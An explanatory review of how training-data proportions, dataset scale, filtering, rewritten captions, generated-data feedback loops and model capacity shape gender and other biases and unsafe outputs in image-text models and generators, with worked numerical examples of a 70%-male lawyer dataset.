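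The source of the data often made more difference than its amount. With 400 million training pairs, the larger model's gender gap for crime labels on FairFace was 0.23 using OpenAI's private collection and 2.18 using LAION. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues similarly concluded from 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets that a model's training data predict its bias.

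In the LAION comparisons, one dataset expansion with looser filtering slightly raised the share of hateful captions. It also made some models' crime labels more unequal, while other models improved. These results don't show that more data generally means more bias.

### One hundred billion pairs

The Google DeepMind experiment in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) varied dataset size while keeping the filters the same. The researchers collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, removing harmful images and personal information but not filtering for quality or language. They then drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs from these, so the three datasets differ in size but contain almost the same proportions of each kind of content.

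The team trained models of the same three sizes on each dataset. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so models trained on the smallest dataset went through it 100 times. Because models of the same size used the same amount of computing, a larger dataset could help only by providing new examples.

Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs made no significant difference on tests built mainly around Western content. The largest model's error on ImageNet, for example, went from 25.6% to 24.9%. Results for the rest of the world improved more. One test uses Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from homes in many countries. The largest model's error in identifying the country after seeing a few examples fell from 59.1% to 53.7%. Performance also improved more for rare languages than for common ones.

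Telugu, an Indian language, accounts for 0.036% of the pairs, or about 360,000 in the smallest dataset and 36 million in the largest. Its share is the same in both, but a model trained on the largest dataset has 100 times as many different Telugu examples to learn from.

More training data did not change the models' bias toward men, measured by how often random ImageNet pictures matched "male" better than "female".

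| Model | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 83.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| Middle | 88.2% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
| Largest | 86.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% |

Most ImageNet pictures show animals or objects, so these figures describe which word the model chooses by default, not the share of men in the training data. The preference stayed at about 85% at every dataset size. The team also used pictures of men and women to compare pairs of occupations, such as "nurse" and "doctor" or "secretary" and "manager". The stereotyped associations were no weaker with 100 billion image-text pairs than with 10 billion.

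Wang and colleagues' claim that larger datasets narrow accuracy gaps between groups is only partly true. Between 10 billion and 100 billion pairs, the gap between world regions on GeoDE, another collection of everyday objects, shrank for all three models, for example from 4.0 to 2.8 points for the middle-sized model. The gap between income levels on Dollar Street changed little, falling by 0.9 points for the smallest and largest models and rising by 0.6 for the middle-sized one.

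These results fit the theory that a model reproduces the proportions in its training data. A larger random sample of the web gives the model more examples of rare things, so it can learn to recognise them. The ratio of men to women does not change, so the extra data does not correct the model's existing skew. In the lawyer example, this suggests that training on a hundred times as many pictures would improve the details of wigs and courtrooms but leave the share of men near 70%.

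Developers have to change a dataset's mixture to change its balance. Wang and colleagues did this for seven rare languages, which together made up about 0.8% of the data, by repeating their image-text pairs until each language reached 1%. Results improved markedly in those languages and fell only slightly in the common ones.

Filtering also changes the mixture, sometimes unintentionally. The team trained one model on the 5 billion English pairs whose picture and text matched best according to CLIP, and another on 5 billion English pairs not filtered for quality. The model trained on filtered data did better on Western tests but worse on tests of cultural diversity. A second filter, trained on the team's own multilingual data, also reduced cultural diversity, so a fault in CLIP is not the only cause of the loss.

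### Finer distinctions and subtler prejudices

More data can also teach a model associations that appear too rarely in a smaller dataset for it to learn. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* examines whether 43 CLIP models reproduce the snap judgements that people make about strangers' faces. Only the models trained on the largest dataset reproduced human impressions of traits that can't be seen, such as trustworthiness. The more widely people shared an impression, the more strongly it appeared in the models.

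The same ability can reduce other errors. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 matching models on tasks with misleading cues. In one task, the model had to tell whether a celebrity had blond hair, and the difficult group was blond men, because most blond people in such photographs are women. The researchers scored each model by its accuracy on the group where it did worst. Models with more training data tended to score better, with a rank correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. In a harder task with two misleading cues, the correlation was 0.41. The models also differed in many other ways, so these correlations do not prove that the additional data caused the improvement.

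Both findings can be true because they concern different kinds of questions. A person's hair colour is visible in the picture, and more examples help a model identify it despite the person's gender. When a model judges trustworthiness from a portrait, it can learn only what people tend to write about such faces, because the portrait doesn't show whether someone is trustworthy.

All the models discussed since the LAION comparison match pictures with texts and do not generate either. Their biases can still reach a generator through a CLIP text encoder or a CLIP filter. Birhane and colleagues show four portraits of Black people that matched "a photo of a criminal" more closely after the model had trained on the larger dataset, with scores rising above LAION's cut-off of 0.28. A developer who used this model as a filter would keep such pairs, while the model trained on less data would have rejected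 them. But we cannot infer how many men a generator would draw from a matching model's preference for the word "male", because the image network learns its proportions from the training pictures.

### A generator trained on controlled mixtures

A direct test requires training the same generator several times on different data. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) did this in *No Safe Dose* for unsafe pictures, a category that includes violence, nudity, hate and self-harm. They assembled nearly 8 million captioned pictures, mostly made by earlier image generators, and an automatic classifier flagged 1.21% as unsafe. They varied the share of unsafe pictures and the size of the dataset. The generator had 1.2 billion parameters, and every version trained for 100,000 steps with 256 pictures per step.

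Each finished model generated pictures from 10,000 test prompts. The last column of the table gives the share that the classifier judged unsafe.

| Training pictures | Unsafe share in training | Number of unsafe pictures | Unsafe share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.21% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
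| 1 million | 1.21% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.21% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

Two of the datasets contain the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, one among 7.94 million pictures and the other among 1 million. The model trained on the larger dataset produced unsafe pictures 20.6% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the model trained on the smaller one. When the researchers held the unsafe share of the training data at 1.21% and cut the number of unsafe pictures from 96,000 to 12,100, the output rate barely changed. They conclude that the output rate depends on the proportion of unsafe pictures rather than their number, at least for datasets of a million pictures or more. The model trained on the smallest dataset produced more unsafe pictures than the proportion in its training data would predict, which they attribute to the dataset's lack of variety.

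The fixed length of training complicates this conclusion. Each run processed 25.6 million pictures, counting repeats. With the 7.94-million-picture dataset, the network was therefore trained on each of the 96,000 unsafe pictures about three times, or 310,000 unsafe examples in total. With the 1-million-picture dataset, which contained the same unsafe pictures, it was trained on each about 26 times, or 2.5 million examples in total. The experiment shows convincingly that the number of different unsafe pictures matters little. However, it cannot separate the effect of their proportion from that of the total amount of training on them, which would require runs of different lengths.

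The rate of unsafe outputs also levels off as the share of unsafe pictures in the training data grows. Raising that share from zero to 1.21% added 4 percentage points to the rate, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. Removing all unsafe pictures did not measurably reduce output quality, and a model three times as large produced unsafe outputs at almost the same rates.

### Unsafe pictures from safe data

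The model trained without any flagged pictures still produced 16.6% unsafe outputs. To check how much this rate varied, the researchers trained five copies from different random starts and generated five sets of pictures with each. The averages for the five copies ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%, with an overall average of 17.7%. With 1.21% unsafe training pictures, they ranged from 21.6% to 22.0%. The ranges do not overlap, so even a small amount of unsafe data had a real effect, but the exact rate without flagged pictures depends partly on chance.

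Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of the floor to the text encoder, which had been trained on web text before the experiment. They replaced it with CLIP and then with SafeCLIP, a version that other researchers retrained to remove unsafe concepts. The floor fell to 14.7% with CLIP and 9.6% with SafeCLIP. In both cases, restoring the unsafe training pictures raised the rate by 3 to 4 points, so the encoder and the training pictures each contributed.

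Some of the floor may come from unsafe pictures that the classifier missed. On a sample of the training data, three other safety classifiers agreed with it only 62% to 70% of the time, so a dataset with no unsafe pictures by one definition contains some by another. A generator can also make a harmful picture by combining harmless elements, such as a knife from one kind of picture and a frightened person from another.

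Later training can raise the rate again. The researchers trained all seven models further on about 3,000 attractive pictures that none of the four classifiers had flagged. The share of unsafe pictures rose in every model, by 4.0 to 9.6 points. They suspect the models became better at drawing realistic pictures, including the unsafe ones that the prompts requested.

### The 17-fold amplification

*No Safe Dose* describes the step from 1.21% unsafe training pictures to 20.6% unsafe outputs as a 17-fold amplification. The division is correct, but the result depends on the test prompts. Of the 10,000 prompts, 9,000 were adversarial, meaning that someone had written or selected them to elicit unsafe pictures. These gave unsafe results 22.8% of the time, and the 1,000 ordinary prompts did so 0.9% of the time. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by the mix of prompts:

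overall rate = adversarial share × 22.8% + ordinary share × 0.9%

With other mixtures, the same model would have produced very different amplification factors.

| Adversarial prompts in the test | Unsafe outputs | Ratio to the 1.21% in training |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20.6% | 17 |
| 50% | 11.9% | 10 |
| 10% | 3.1% | 2.6 |
| None | 0.9% | 0.7 |

When given only ordinary prompts, the model produced a slightly smaller share of unsafe pictures than its training data contained. The difference was larger for the dataset with 829,000 unsafe pictures, which made up 9.6% of the training data, compared with 0.5% of the outputs from ordinary prompts. Friedrich and colleagues regard the remaining rate of about 1% as classifier noise.

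The ratio also counts the floor as amplification, although the unsafe training pictures did not cause it. Subtracting the floor leaves 4 percentage points at a training share of 1.21%, or about three times that share. At a training share of 9.6%, it leaves 9.8 points, almost exactly the share itself. A fairer baseline would be the share of unsafe pictures among training pictures whose captions resemble the adversarial prompts. The researchers do not report that share, but it is probably well above 1.21%. The experiment is good evidence that unsafe training data make a generator easier to misuse, but it does little to show that generators produce unsafe pictures at 17 times their share of the training data.

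### From unsafe pictures to social bias

The experiment bears on social bias only indirectly. A single picture can be judged unsafe, but a gender skew is visible only across many pictures, such as a set of portraits of lawyers that shows mostly men. The adversarial prompts were also requests for unsafe content, while a prompt like "a lawyer" doesn't specify a gender. The very low rate of unsafe pictures with ordinary prompts is therefore no reassurance about gender skew, which appears precisely when the prompt is neutral.

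Nudity and sexual content closely followed the training share, but hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship with it. The researchers suggest that a network needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, while hate depends more on context and may come mainly through the text encoder. Stereotypes are more like hate in this respect, so the training share may predict them less well than nudity.

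The result about different pictures probably carries over, because it agrees with the theory of training and with the Google DeepMind study. Adding pictures of lawyers in the same 70-to-30 ratio should not change the share of men in the generated pictures. Changing the ratio should change that share, but the curve for unsafe pictures is a poor guide to how much, because it rises steeply at first and then flattens, while a model that copied its data faithfully would match the share of men in its training data at every ratio.

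## How filters, rewritten captions and generated data change the training set

If the ratio of men to women in the training pictures determines the ratio in a generator's output, anything that alters the training set matters. Developers discard most of what they collect from the web, often replace the captions, and increasingly add material generated by other models. Few of these steps concern gender, but they can still change the 70% figure.

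Few developers train on the raw web, partly because alt-text is often missing or unhelpful. *Who's in and who's out?* cites a survey of the home pages of a million popular websites, in which 22.1% of the images had no alt-text and 10.9% of the rest had only an uninformative word such as "blank". Many other page authors write alt-text to attract search engines. Developers therefore use a program to score each item, then filter the items by a score threshold. The score may measure how well a caption fits its picture, how likely the picture is to be pornographic, or how much a web page resembles an encyclopedia.

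### How a small difference in pass rates moves a share

Take 10,000 pictures of lawyers, 7,000 of men and 3,000 of women. A filter keeps 30% of the pictures of men and 27% of those of women, which leaves 2,100 and 810. The share of men has risen from 70% to 72.2%. In general,

new odds = old odds × (pass rate for men ÷ pass rate for women)

where the odds are the number of men divided by the number of women. Several filters in a row multiply the odds several times. Three filters that each favour men by a ratio of 1.1 would raise the share from 70% to 75.6%.

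The effect also depends on how strict the threshold is. Suppose the scores of both groups follow a normal distribution, and pictures of men score a tenth of a standard deviation higher on average. The two curves overlap almost completely, but the relative difference between them is largest at the highest scores.

| Share of all pictures that the filter keeps | Men among the remaining lawyers |
|---|---|
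| 90% | 70.4% |
| 30% | 72.4% |
| 5% | 74.2% |
| 1% | 75.3% |

A developer who wants only the very best data therefore gets a larger shift from the same slight preference in the score.

### Women lost to a filter for sexual pictures

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company tried to keep violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. OpenAI trained classifiers on a few hundred examples per category, had people label difficult cases, and set the thresholds low enough to catch nearly everything, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break any rules.

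To test the filters, OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier generator, on the full data and another on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first version produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men. OpenAI suspected this was because pictures on the web may show women in sexual contexts more often, and because the classifiers may have flagged harmless pictures of women by mistake.

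A count of words in the captions supported this explanation. The filters cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. Pass rates of 86% for women and 94% for men would raise the share of men among the lawyers from 70% to 71.8%. That change is far too small to turn a mostly male set of chief executives into an almost entirely male one. The filter may have removed a larger share of pictures of female executives than of women in general, or the models may have amplified the change. OpenAI gave no counts for the generated pictures, so its account does not distinguish between these possibilities.

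OpenAI corrected the imbalance caused by filtering by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight. Its example starts with equal numbers of cat and dog pictures. If a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining pictures are of cats. Counting the training error on every dog picture twice restores the balance.

For real pictures, nobody has to name the categories. OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, and set

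weight = P(unfiltered | picture) ÷ P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, pictures like it are four times as common there as in the filtered set, so the picture counts four times during training. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier crude so that it would recognise the broad kinds of picture that the filter had made rarer. A very accurate classifier would have learned the filter's exact rule instead.

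After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values, and a GLIDE model trained further with the weights behaved much more like the model trained on unfiltered data. Reweighting aims only to restore the proportions from before filtering, so it would return the lawyers to 70% men. It cannot bring back a kind of picture that the filter removed completely.

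According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company relaxed the broad filters for sexual and violent pictures from the previous version and added narrower ones for the worst material, such as graphic sexual content. The change enlarged the dataset and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

Removing duplicates, which is also a kind of filtering, took out almost a quarter of DALL·E 2's training pictures, far more than the filters for sex and violence did. This step can raise or lower the share of men in the training set, depending on whom the repeated pictures show. For example, if a few stock photographs of male lawyers appear on thousands of websites, removing the copies would lower the share of men.

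### Who passes the CLIP filter

Filters that compare pictures with captions remove much more. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong and colleagues examined DataComp, an academic project for comparing ways of filtering image-text data. Its raw collection holds 12.8 billion pairs, and its standard CLIP filter keeps the highest-scoring 30%. The team applied that filter to a sample of 12.8 million pairs and compared pass rates across groups.

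To measure gender, they ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 of the pictures and used about 11,000 that showed a single face. The software labelled 42.1% more faces as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. The share labelled male therefore rose from 58.7% to 62.1%. The same ratio of pass rates would raise the share of men among the lawyers from 70% to 72.9%, so this one filtering step has a larger effect than OpenAI's filters for sex and violence would have.

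A second method, which assigned each face a gender by comparing its CLIP vector with those of reference portraits, gave a smaller difference. The filter kept 27.6% of the male faces and 24.9% of the female ones. The margin of error on this 2.7-point gap is about 2.3 points, so we can be fairly confident that the filter kept a larger share of male faces, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

The averages combine opposite effects at different ages. Among people who looked younger than 20, girls and young women were more numerous than boys and young men and passed more often. At older ages, men were more numerous and passed more often, and older women had particularly low pass rates. Most lawyers are well over 20, so the shift for them could be larger than average.

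Captions with "career" or "technology" passed the filter more often when they also mentioned a man, and captions with "queen" passed more often when they mentioned a woman. Such a filter can therefore strengthen a stereotyped association even when it barely changes the total numbers of men and women.

Language produced the largest differences. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample and passed 48% of the time, against 30% for all captions, which implies that filtering raises their share to about 57%. This is to be expected because OpenAI trained CLIP on English text. Websites from Western countries also passed more often, and pictures from stock-photo sites passed most often. Stock photographs usually have accurate captions, but they show posed models in offices or courtrooms staged to suit advertisers.

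Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", meaning that the filter removes more from groups that are already scarce. The results for gender and language fit this description, but those for race do not fit it well. Faces that CLIP placed closest to Black reference portraits passed most often, followed by Latino, White and Asian ones, although White faces were two thirds of the total. The researchers also caution that the cause of a pass rate cannot be inferred from the rate alone. If pictures of one group came mainly from websites with careful alt-text, they would pass more often even through an unbiased filter.

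### Scoring pictures for beauty

Developers of image generators often add a filter for attractiveness. LAION trained a small network to predict, from a picture's CLIP vector, how people would rate its appearance on a scale from 1 to 10. In the later stages of training, the developers of Stable Diffusion used only pictures with a predicted score of about 5 or more, roughly a quarter of the English pairs.

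An aesthetic score reflects the taste of the people who gave the ratings. If they preferred glossy studio portraits, and studio portraits of lawyers mostly show men, the filter would raise the share of men among lawyers even if no rater considered gender. The filter also makes amplification harder to measure. Someone who measures the share of men among lawyers in all of LAION, rather than in the part that passed the filter, will attribute the filter's effect to the model.

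### Captions rewritten by a model

Many developers now also replace alt-text with descriptions written by a captioning model. OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 on a mixture of 95% machine-written captions and 5% original ones. A generator trained on longer, more accurate captions learns to follow detailed prompts. The new captions also change which pictures the generator learns to associate with a word such as "lawyer", even though the pictures themselves stay the same.

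In the earlier example, men were 70% of the pictured lawyers but 83% of those whose captions didn't mention gender. A captioning model that omits gender equally often for men and women would lower that share to 70%. New captions could therefore remove much of the apparent amplification that Seshadri and colleagues traced to wording.

Rewritten captions can also introduce a new skew. Suppose a training set has pictures of 70 men and 30 women in court, and the captioning model writes "lawyer" for 90% of the men but only 60% of the women, calling the other women "a woman in a suit". The word "lawyer" then appears with 63 men and 18 women, and a generator that learned these captions perfectly would show men in 78% of its pictures of lawyers.

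In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) measured faults of this kind in two captioning models they had trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs captioned by paid workers. One model used the wrong gender in 5% of its captions and the other in 11%. The team then hid all gendered words and had a program guess the person's gender from the rest of the caption. The program scored 3.6 points higher on each model's captions than on the human ones, so the models' wording was more stereotyped than the captions they had learned from. Current captioning models are much more accurate, which should reduce outright mistakes but may not change how often the captions mention a person's job.

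### Blocklists and quality scores for text

The simplest text filter is a blocklist, which removes any page containing a listed word. The widely used C4 collection applied one aimed mainly at obscene and sexual words. A blocklist ignores context, so it also removes medical advice, reports about abuse and discussions of sexuality.

Small differences in vocabulary have large effects when a single listed word is enough to remove a page. Suppose listed words make up one in 1,000 words on pages about gay life and one in 5,000 on other pages. If they occur independently at those rates, about 61% of 500-word pages about gay life pass the filter, compared with about 90% of other pages of the same length.

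Hong and colleagues report that Dodge and colleagues (2021) found the C4 blocklist was more likely to remove pages that mentioned marginalised groups. Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern in image-caption pairs. The CLIP filter kept pairs whose captions contained words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" much less often than pairs with other identity words, although CLIP is not instructed to detect offensive text.

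Other filters select for quality. The developers of GPT-3 trained a classifier to recognise text resembling sources they considered good, such as Wikipedia, and used it to select web pages. According to Hong and colleagues, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of filter on writing from schools and found that it gave higher scores to text from larger schools and from wealthier and more urban areas. Lucy and colleagues (2024) applied quality and language filters to pages on which website owners describe themselves, and found that pass rates differed by topic and by where in the world the owner came from.

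These studies measured who wrote the remaining text, but the effect on a model's pronouns is harder to predict. If a quality filter gives higher scores to encyclopedia-like pages, the lawyers mentioned in the text it keeps will mainly be people whom encyclopedias describe. Filters have also become stricter. Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection from 2024, keeps only pages that a classifier scores at least 3 out of 5 for educational value, which removes more than 90% of the text. In the bell-curve example, a filter this strict produces a noticeable shift even if it favors some pages only slightly.

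Strict filtering helps models learn more per GPU-hour, and the *No Safe Dose* experiment found that removing unsafe pictures lowers the rate of unsafe outputs. But in the study of 100 billion pairs, filtering worsened performance on cultural diversity.

### What happens when models train on generated data

Generated data enter a training set when developers add them on purpose, often because they need more data than people have produced, or when web crawlers collect them along with other web content. Either way, a new model learns partly from the output of an older one, and any skew that the older model added becomes part of the data.

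The effect over several rounds depends on what happens to the original data. Suppose each generator slightly exaggerates what it learned by raising the odds of the majority to the power 1.1. For the lawyers, the odds are 7/3, or 2.33. Raising them to the power 1.1 gives 2.54, so 71.7% of the lawyers in the first generator's output are men. The table gives the share of men in the output in each round under three policies.

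| Round | Generated pictures replace the originals | Half of each round's data is original | Each round adds to all earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 79.7% | 73.6% | 74.2% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 73.7% | 75.5% |

When generated data replaces the original data, the exaggeration grows each round, and almost no women remain by round 20. If half of every training set is original data, the share of men levels off near 72% in the training set and 74% in the output.

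In the last column, the developer keeps the originals and adds an equal number of generated pictures in each round. The share of men rises slowly because the older data stay in the training set, but it never levels off. It would take nearly 80 rounds to reach the level that replacement reaches in five.

The power of 1.1 is made up for this example. If a generator reproduced the proportions in its data exactly, the power would be 1 and the average share would stay at 70% under every policy.

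### Models that sample and models that choose

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) tested how a labelling program's gender bias changes when it is retrained partly on its own labels. They used the activity photographs in which Zhao and colleagues had found the exaggeration of female cooks, and selected activities where women were 60% to 80% of the people. Women made up about 70% of the people in this data, but a program trained on it labelled 90% as women. The researchers then added newly labelled pictures in each round and retrained the program. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the program had labelled 80% of the new pictures itself, and 95% when it had labelled half.

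Unlike the labelling program, which always chose the most likely answer, a language model that drew its words at random produced the same share of toxic texts after 13 rounds as at the start, 14.5%. This was so even though the model had written 80% of each round's new texts. The program for labelling animals also stayed close to its data. In a collection where half of the pictures showed dogs, the share it labelled as dogs rose by less than one percentage point in 90 rounds.

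Taori and Hashimoto also proved an upper limit on the drift:

total drift ≤ (m + k) / m × δ

Here *m* is the number of new human-made examples per round, *k* is the number of model-made ones, and δ is the largest possible difference between a model's output and its own training data. The limit assumes that δ does not grow with the dataset. If half of the new data are human-made, the total drift is at most twice the drift of a single round. The worked example is consistent with this, since each generator adds about 1.9 points once the process has settled, and the output ends 3.7 points above the original 70%. If no new human-made data arrive, *m* is zero and the formula gives no limit, as in the last column of the table.

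### How rare things disappear

Even a generator that reproduces the proportions in its training data can lose rare material by chance. Suppose one picture in 1,000 shows a lawyer in a wheelchair, and each generator trains on 1,000 pictures from the previous one. There is a 37% chance that those 1,000 include no such picture. The new generator then has no example to learn from, so later generators will probably not produce one either. With 10,000 pictures per round, the chance of having no example falls to about one in 20,000.

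Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made this kind of loss widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained chains of models, each on the output of the one before, and reported irreversible defects in the later ones. Rare cases disappear first, and after enough rounds the outputs become nearly identical, the end state described by the name "model collapse".

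In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied which groups disappear when image generators are trained in a chain, each on the output of the one before. They built chains for faces and for coloured digits, and used classifiers to label 1,000 images from each generation. In the chain that started from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the less common gender fell to 0% within ten generations. A chain that started from coloured house numbers also came to produce mostly the majority colour.

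Two other chains did not follow this pattern. The generators trained on FairFace, a collection balanced between men and women and across seven racial groups, kept the overall balance between groups, but their pictures deteriorated badly. Handwritten digits drifted towards a shape like an 8, while the balance of colours changed little. A collapsing chain therefore does not always converge on the original majority.

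These tests are extreme. By the researchers' own criterion, the generated faces stopped being useful as training data within one to five generations, and no developer would keep retraining a product that generated such faces. A classifier that learned gender from clear photographs may also be unreliable on them, so the 0% figure could partly reflect labelling errors.

Training on half original data greatly slowed the decline, as the worked example suggests. Wyllie and colleagues also tried selecting each training batch from a pool a quarter to a third larger, so that the batch had more equal numbers from every group. Doing this for the generators kept the groups more balanced in all four datasets. It could not make the CelebA groups equal, because a small pool from a skewed generator contains too few pictures of the rarer group.

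### A single round of generated pictures

In a more realistic case, a developer's next web crawl includes pictures from existing generators. Chen and colleagues simulated this by taking 2.8 million image-text pairs from the web and replacing 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the pictures with ones Stable Diffusion made from the same captions. They trained a CLIP-type model three times on each version and tested how differently it treated groups of people.

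The results were mixed, though the researchers had expected the bias to grow. The gap between age groups in finding the right picture for a caption widened steadily as the share of generated pictures rose. Some gaps between men and women narrowed, and the gap between skin tones in the same search task did not change. Half of the results showed no clear trend. Of two captioning models trained on COCO in the same way, one rose from 1.1 to 3.1 on the measure of skin-tone stereotyping, and the other started and ended at 2.2.

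Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that Stable Diffusion often blurred faces in groups, which left less information about gender and age to learn from. The other is that the original photographs were already skewed, so replacing them with skewed generated images changed little. In COCO's validation pictures, for instance, 69% of the people labelled by gender are men.

The experiment's design probably also limited the drift. The images were generated from the original captions, many of which state whether the person is a man or a woman. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion nearly always follows such words, so the captions usually determined the gender shown. When people generate and upload pictures of "a lawyer", their prompts may specify gender less often. The experiment also covers only one round and measures models that match or describe pictures, so it does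 not rule out a slow drift over a chain of generators.

*Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) also found mixed results for image classifiers retrained repeatedly as generated images were added to their training data. Whether the bias grew depended on the dataset, the network design and the quality of the generator.

### Biographies that a model rewrites

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) is the most direct recent test on language models. The team trained a half-billion-parameter model on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, the team trained it on those, and the cycle ran for five rounds. In one version, the model completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens, so it generated roughly half of the text. In another, it received three real examples and wrote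 a whole biography.

After each round, the model had to pick the right profession for a real biography from two similar ones, such as nurse and physician. The team measured how much its success rate differed between biographies of men and women in the same profession, then combined these differences into one overall gap. They also tested the model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

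| Version | Gender gap before → after five rounds | MMLU before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Completed biographies | 13.2 → 19.4 | 42.1% → 32.1% |
| Whole biographies | 13.2 → 13.5 | 42.1% → 24.6% |
| Completed, training restarted each round | 13.2 → 17.9 | 42.1% → 39.1% |
| Whole, training restarted each round | 13.2 → 18.9 | 42.1% → 37.3% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness declines before general ability does. The strongest evidence comes from the runs that restarted from an earlier model in each round. With completed biographies, the gap rose from 13.2 to 17.5 in the first round while the MMLU score did not change.

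The runs that kept training the same model are less convincing. With completed biographies, the largest jump in the gap came in the fourth round, when the exam score had already fallen by more than eight points. With whole biographies, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and then returned almost to its starting point, but by then the model's exam score was no better than guessing. A model that has lost most of its abilities can treat men and women more equally because it performs badly for both. The other bias tests also gave conflicting results. In the version with the largest increase in the gap, one measure of stereotyping doubled, while the share of stereotyped sentences that the model preferred fell from 57.8% to 55.6%.

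### Adding generated data without discarding the original

The chains of models that collapse completely are trained without any real data after the first round. But on the web, most old pages remain when new ones appear. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared the two cases and found that models did not collapse when generated data accumulated alongside the original data.

Later work has qualified this without overturning it. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable if models train on generated data alone, but several studies have found that accumulating data, or keeping the proportion of real data high enough, reduces the damage. The review also says that even a small proportion of generated data can cause some collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result that mixing in real data does not always prevent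 it, and suggests that long-term stability may require fresh real data in every round. It proposes selecting which generated pictures to train on, and this improved the quality and novelty of a diffusion model's output.

The studies disagree partly because they define collapse differently. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several of the eight definitions that earlier researchers had identified. Under the strictest, any increase in error compared with training on real data alone counts as collapse. Others require that rare cases disappear, or that the usual relation between data and performance no longer holds. A mixture of real and generated data can therefore avoid collapse under one definition but not under another.

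A stable overall error is weak evidence that a skew like the lawyers' has not changed. In the worked example with half original data, the generator ends up showing 74% men, a shift too small to stand out in the overall error. Counting the men and women in each new batch before training on it would show the change directly.

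## What model size and training do to bias

Two networks trained on the same pictures can generate different shares of male lawyers. If 70% of the lawyers in the training pictures are men, the training error is lowest for a network that reproduces that share, but real networks have limited capacity, and developers stop training them before they reach that minimum. Developers also shrink many finished models to run on fewer GPUs. Much of the research on these effects concerns classifiers, and only part of it applies to generators.

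### One answer or a random draw

Suppose a model has to fill in "his" or "her" in 100 texts about lawyers, 70 of them about men. The lawyer's first name appears several sentences before the gap. A small model may fail to use the name and rely on the word "lawyer" beside the gap, which is an easier cue. It then estimates a 70% chance of "his" in every text.

| Program | "His" for the 70 men | "His" for the 30 women | "His" overall |
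|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the name | 70 | 0 | 70% |
| Ignores the name and draws at random | 49 | 21 | 70% |
| Ignores the name and gives the likeliest answer | 70 | 30 | 100% |

As with the cooking pictures, having to choose one answer amplifies the skew, so the classifier in the last row calls every lawyer a man. A generator that relies on the same easy cue misgenders many people, but its random draws keep the overall share of men at 70%.

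Too little training can weaken a skew in a generative model. A language model learns how common each word is before it learns how context changes that frequency. If "his" makes up 60% of the uses of "his" and "her" in the training set, a model at that early stage would write "his" rather than "her" about 60% of the time after "lawyer", and nearly as often after "nurse".

### Amplification in image classifiers

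Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, tested classifiers on images with an artificial bias. They randomly split an image dataset's categories into two classes and inverted light and dark in some of the images. In one version, 70% of the inverted images belonged to the same class. A network that classified images only by whether they were inverted would put all the inverted ones in that class, amplifying the bias by 30 percentage points.

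The researchers varied the networks' width, their depth (from 8 to 110 layers) and a penalty on large parameters, training 20 networks for each setting. Amplification was lowest at medium capacity and increased at lower and higher capacities. They suspect that small networks depend on the reversal because it is easy to see, while large ones have the capacity to use it as additional evidence and become overconfident. The penalty that gave the least amplification was nearly three times the one that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may accept some avoidable amplification.

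Amplification also varied with the amount of training data. It was low with very little data, probably because the networks learned accidental patterns instead of the skew. It was higher with a moderate amount and then fell as the training set grew further.

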